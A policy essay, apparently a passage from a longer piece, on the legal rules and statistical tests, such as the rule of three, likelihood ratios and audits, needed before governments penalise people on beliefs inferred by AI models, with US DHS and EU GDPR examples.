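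Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a contract, a law or their explicit consent allows it. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the banks made the decisions. By the same reasoning, a flag that officials nearly always follow could count as an automated decision.

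But neither article sets an error rate, and a separate directive covers police work. The text may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that EU legislators were still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR and had delayed a vote because they disagreed about the proposal's content.

### The American "principal basis" test

Ines lives in the United States, where the main policy on government AI is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including social media monitoring by law enforcement and risk assessments of foreign nationals who want access to the country.

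The memo requires an agency to test such a system before use in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency that can't inspect the model, such as a rented commercial one, must still test it by querying it and observing the answers. Someone who had no part in the development must review an impact assessment, and people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal "when appropriate". The memo sets no error rate and doesn't tell agencies to measure false positives. Intelligence agencies and small pilot programmes are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the precautions in writing.

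FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 high-impact AI uses in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January inventory, and another 46 that DHS had decided were not high-impact although OMB's categories presumed they were. For most of those 46, DHS's reason was that the AI only supported a decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that a person can't review an AI's output as though they hadn't seen it. By the time an official reads the output, the system has already selected what to show and what to leave out.

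Under OMB's text, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact. But according to a footnote, AI can be one part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. The dispute is therefore about how much officials rely on the output, which an agency could measure by giving the same files to two groups of officials and showing the flags to only one group. If officials confirmed 40% of the files when they saw a flag and 10% when they didn't, three-quarters of the confirmations in the group that saw flags would be due to the flag, and the agency could hardly deny that the flag was a principal basis.

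According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the July update to DHS's AI inventory downgraded a border identity tool without giving a reason and erased the information about its risks. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt a tool from the precautions, although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. For a new airport screening tool, DHS wrote that an appeal process was not applicable.

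An agency can also follow the disclosure rules without disclosing much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that it gives little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) is harsher, arguing that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

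Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that the version of DHS's own directive in effect since September still prohibits improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But the directive lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

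### Courtrooms, credit files and company terms

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a technique's "known or potential rate of error" when they decide whether a jury may hear expert evidence. An expert who testified that a model had identified Ines as a supporter could therefore be asked for the model's error rate. But the error rate is only one of several factors, and a judge can admit a technique without a firm figure. The question also comes up only at trial. An official cancelling a visa doesn't have to satisfy a judge, and immigration courts don't have to follow the federal rules of evidence.

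The rule for consumer reports sounds the strictest. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, companies that sell reports used in hiring, lending or renting must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". An employer who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant, who can then dispute the report.

A case under this law involved flags much like Ines's. The credit bureau TransUnion compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and marked possible matches on their credit reports. A jury found that this procedure broke the accuracy rule. The claim covered 8,185 people, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another company could sue over it. The others had false alerts in their files, but nobody outside had read them. If courts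 treated belief flags the same way, Ines couldn't sue over a flag until somebody used it.

The Act would probably cover a vendor that sold belief flags to employers, but it doesn't cover an agency that produces flags for its own use.

AI developers also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. A developer can change its terms at any time and decides when to enforce them, and those terms don't apply to an agency that runs another company's open model on its own computers.

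### How forensic scientists report a match

A DNA analyst who matches blood from a crime scene to a suspect can estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the match is if the blood came from the suspect than if it came from a stranger. The analyst can't work out the probability that the blood is the suspect's, because that also depends on the alibi, the witnesses and how many other people could have been there. In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes therefore tells experts to report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court.

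The guideline also suggests describing a ratio from 2 to 10 as "weak support" and one from 10 to 100 as "moderate support". The 80%/20% belief model's flags have a ratio of 4, so they would count as weak support. Even the 99%/1% model's flags, with a ratio of 99, would count as only moderate support. An official would probably hesitate longer before acting on "weak support" than on "yes, 4 out of 5".

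Part of this practice suits belief inference well because it separates what a tester can measure from what depends on the population, and it works for each confidence level separately. In the invented test of 200 people, the model flagged 20 supporters and 15 others with a confidence below 5, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If Ines's flag, which had a confidence of 4, was one of these, it raises the probability that she supports the group from 1% to only 1.3%, not to the 3.9% that applies to all flags together.

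In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal criticised a footwear examiner who had calculated a likelihood ratio from uncertain figures about how common a type of shoe was. A likelihood ratio for a language model's flags about people's beliefs would deserve the same criticism until somebody has tested the model on the people it will screen.

Leaving the starting odds to the decision maker works less well here than with DNA evidence in court. A jury hears other evidence before it weighs the DNA, but an official who screens visa holders may have no other evidence, and people tend to ignore base rates even when they have them. If told that a supporter is four times as likely to be flagged as anyone else, many officials would conclude that the odds are four to one that Ines is a supporter, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. An agency should therefore report the likelihood ratio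 together with the resulting precision at realistic base rates.

### What a minimum report would contain

Before an agency uses an inferred belief in deciding any penalty, it should have to complete a report with at least these nine items. The entries are invented and describe a model far better than any in the published tests.

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Has endorsed the group's attacks in writing within the past two years |
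| Fixed system | Model version, prompt, settings and date of test |
| False-positive rate | No wrong flags among 71,100 people from the screened population, so at most about 1 in 23,700 |
| Precision | Of every 100 people flagged, about 95 meet the definition, if 1 in 1,000 of those screened do |
| Groups and languages | The same figures for each, with the number tested |
| Confidence | How often answers at each level were right, and how often the model answered "can't tell" |
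| Reviewers | Confirmed 90 of 100 flagged files and 1 of 100 others, without knowing which were which |
| Notice and appeal | Everyone flagged told before any penalty, with numbers of appeals and reversals |
| Audit of unflagged people | 3,000 chosen at random, none found to meet the definition |

The target comes first because every other number depends on it. If officials can't agree whether a post is "anti-American", the agency can't count the model's mistakes. Two officials should independently label the same sample of cases, and the agency should report how often they agreed. A good reason to insist on a target as narrow as the one in the table is that it may make belief inference unnecessary, since an official can read the endorsement and check its context.

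The system has to stay fixed because small changes can alter its error rates. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified 8% of commenters it knew slightly at low reasoning effort and 38% at maximum effort, with the same prompt. OMB's memo uses the term "significant modification" for a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new model, prompt, threshold or purpose should void the report. Bowman warned that DHS's policy of sharing AI models between its offices could lead one office to reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different mission.

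### How many people a test needs

The hardest item to supply is the false-positive rate. Suppose an agency tests n people who don't hold the belief and the model wrongly flags none of them. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−f × n). This falls to 5% when f × n is about 3, so the agency can be 95% confident that

false-positive rate ≤ 3 ÷ n

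Statisticians call this the rule of three. It turns the error rates an agency would need into numbers of people, assuming as before that the model finds 80% of supporters:

| Precision wanted | Base rate | Highest allowed false-positive rate | People to test, with no wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1 in 124 | 370 |
| 95% | 10% | 1 in 214 | 640 |
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 2,350 | 7,100 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 23,700 | 71,100 |

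One wrong flag raises the last requirement to about 112,000 people, and two raise it to about 149,000. These have to be different people, so 70,000 comments by 3,000 people are not enough, because a model that misreads someone's way of writing in one comment will misread it in others.

A model that only just meets the limit would nearly always fail the test, because it has a 5% chance of getting through 71,100 people without an error. A model with half the allowed error rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the allowed rate would pass 74% of the time. An agency would need either a much better model than the limit requires or a much larger test.

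Research on detecting AI-written text shows the limits of even a careful study. Desai and colleagues argue that a detector needs a near-zero false-positive rate because falsely accusing a human writer is far worse than missing AI text. The best commercial detector in their study, Pangram, flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. By the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,200, more than seven times the 1 in 23,700 in the table. A rate measured on one kind of text also doesn't carry over to another. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of those 9,687 texts, but it flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram classed as human. The researchers couldn't verify who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may have been right.

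An agency could run the model on a random sample of 71,100 people from the population it means to screen and investigate only those it flags, rather than interview everyone. When a belief is rare, nearly everyone in the sample lacks it, so missing a few supporters among the unflagged hardly changes the count of non-supporters. With a base rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, a model good enough for the last row would flag about 57 supporters. Investigators would count a flag as wrong if they couldn't confirm it with evidence from outside the posts. The 80%/20% model would flag about 14,200 people. If the agency believes the sample contains at most a few hundred supporters, it would know that this model had failed before investigating anyone.

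Investigators may be unable to confirm a private sympathy, in which case the model would fail the test even if its inference was correct. That seems the right result when a visa depends on the model's inference. The test also scans tens of thousands of people whom nobody suspects, so the agency should delete the results afterwards and penalize no one based on them.

### Why past penalties can't supply the error rates

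An agency with years of closed cases might prefer to measure accuracy from those. If it flagged 20,000 people and its officials cancelled 15,000 of their visas, it could claim that the model was right 75% of the time.

The cancellations record what officials decided, and many of the officials had seen the flag. There is also the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and other researchers named in 2017, in which existing decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. In their example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a judge releases that defendant, so the records contain no outcome for the people whom judges jailed.

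The gaps are worse for belief flags. The agency can't calculate sensitivity or a false-positive rate, because both require outcomes for people it never flagged, and it has none. It also can't learn what the people it penalised would have done without the penalty. If Ines goes back to Tunisia, nobody will learn whether she would have helped an armed group over the next four years had she stayed. With bail, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones who received similar cases, and see what the defendants released only by the lenient judges went on to do. That method needs an outcome that can eventually be observed, such as a missed court date, and a private sympathy may never be.

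Successful appeals have the same defect, because they reveal some errors, but only among people who knew about the flag, could pay a lawyer and were still in the country.

### Figures the official needs

The report should give precision as a count at a stated base rate, because an official who reads "95% accurate" will probably misunderstand it. The agency has to choose the base rate, so it should cite a source for it and also give the result at a lower rate. In the table's example, 95 of every 100 people flagged meet the definition if the base rate is 1 in 1,000, but only 65 do if it is 1 in 10,000.

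Each group and language needs its own results because the rule of three applies to each one separately. Suppose only 300 of the 71,100 people in the test wrote in Arabic, and the model flagged none of them. Their false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision for Arabic writers could then be as low as 7%. If the agency translates Arabic posts before the model reads them, it has to test the translation too.

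Testers need sensitive data on people's religion or ethnicity to calculate error rates for each group. Article 4a, added by the EU's 2026 amendments, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. They must delete it afterwards. The trend in the United States is the opposite, as DHS's new directive removed or edited earlier language on equity.

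The agency should report how often the model's answers at each confidence level were right, after correcting for the base rate of the screened population. It should also count the times the model answered "can't tell". A vendor can reduce the false-positive rate by having the model decline every difficult case, which is good if the agency then leaves those people alone. If the agency investigates them instead, it should count each "can't tell" as a flag.

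### Reviewers, appeals and audits

The report should include human review only if the agency has measured how well it works. The agency should give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged files without revealing which are which, and publish how often they confirm each kind. If it continues this test permanently, it will also notice when reviewers become careless.

Notifying the flagged person improves accuracy because that person often has the missing evidence. Ines could send the official a link to the thread in five minutes. ICE takes nearly the opposite approach. *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that an ICE document describes not posting as the way to opt out of its monitoring. Staying silent would not help with comments Ines has already made, and she would have to give up lawful speech to avoid a machine's mistake. An investigator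 who suspects a real plot may have to delay notice, which is a reason to ask a judge for an exception in that case.

Random audits of unflagged people are the only way to find out whether the model misses supporters or the assumed base rate is badly wrong, but even large audits leave considerable uncertainty. If investigators check 3,000 unflagged people and find no supporters, as many as 1 in 1,000 unflagged people could still be supporters, the same rate the agency assumed for the whole population. To show that at most 1 in 5,000 are supporters, investigators would have to check about 15,000 and find none. Investigating that many people without suspicion is intrusive, so an agency could fairly limit the audit to records it already holds and accept a less precise estimate of missed cases.

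### Objections to requiring all this

Publishing error rates would do little to help the people an agency is looking for, though agencies will object that it would. A supporter who learns that the model finds 80% of supporters doesn't learn how to be among the other 20%, and the prompt can stay secret. If some supporters did evade the model, its sensitivity would fall, but the risk to innocent people would stay roughly the same. The National Research Council published its estimates for polygraph screening of staff at nuclear weapons laboratories. Where a figure is sensitive, a judge or an auditor with a security clearance could see the full report. The definition of the target can't stay secret, since people are entitled to know what they may lose a visa for.

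Running the model costs little. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words. At that price, reading one such document from each of 71,100 people would cost about $1,900. Investigating the people it flags costs more. If 60 people were flagged and each took 40 hours, the work would take 2,400 hours, a little over a year for one official. According to Wilkinson, ICE awarded a $125 million contract in September 2026 for services that would allow it to monitor a million people, so a test of this size is affordable. The expensive part is finding enough known supporters to measure sensitivity, and for some groups that may be impossible. In that case, the agency should report sensitivity as unknown and rely on the direct count of confirmed flags.

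A better objection is that nobody demands such figures from human officials. John Armstrong cancelled Öztürk's visa without formal guidance or a measured error rate. If the rule applied only to models, agencies might go back to officials who make more errors. Testing officials and models on the same blind files answers much of this objection, because the agency can then compare the two. OMB's memo already directs agencies to assess the benefits of high-impact AI against their existing processes. If a model with a reviewer made fewer false accusations than officials alone, that would be a good argument for using it to discard weak cases.

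Opponents of surveillance argue that accuracy reports are not enough and that only a ban will do. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to prohibit any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using or buying AI tools that analyse sentiment across whole populations' online speech. On this view, an accuracy report makes the practice seem respectable. The argument for a ban is right about protected beliefs, since even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't justify penalties for them.

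But bans have gaps too. The proposal targets law enforcement and scans of whole populations, so it might not cover a visa office that runs forty comments by one student through a chatbot. The EU's ban on inferring politics covers faces but not text. DHS already prohibits some large-scale monitoring, but one official can lift the prohibition. A ban may also lead people to continue the practice in secret, without any testing.

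The two approaches work better together. Legislators could forbid penalties for protected beliefs however accurate the model is, and require the report for other uses, such as deciding which visa files an official reads first. For that use, 50% precision might be enough, and at a base rate of 1% an agency could support it with a clean test of about 370 people. No published test comes close to meeting the requirement for cancelling a visa over a rare belief, so in practice the requirement would ban such cancellations until one does. Legislators would have to put the requirement in a statute without a waiver, because an agency that can exempt itself will probably do so where its figures are worst.
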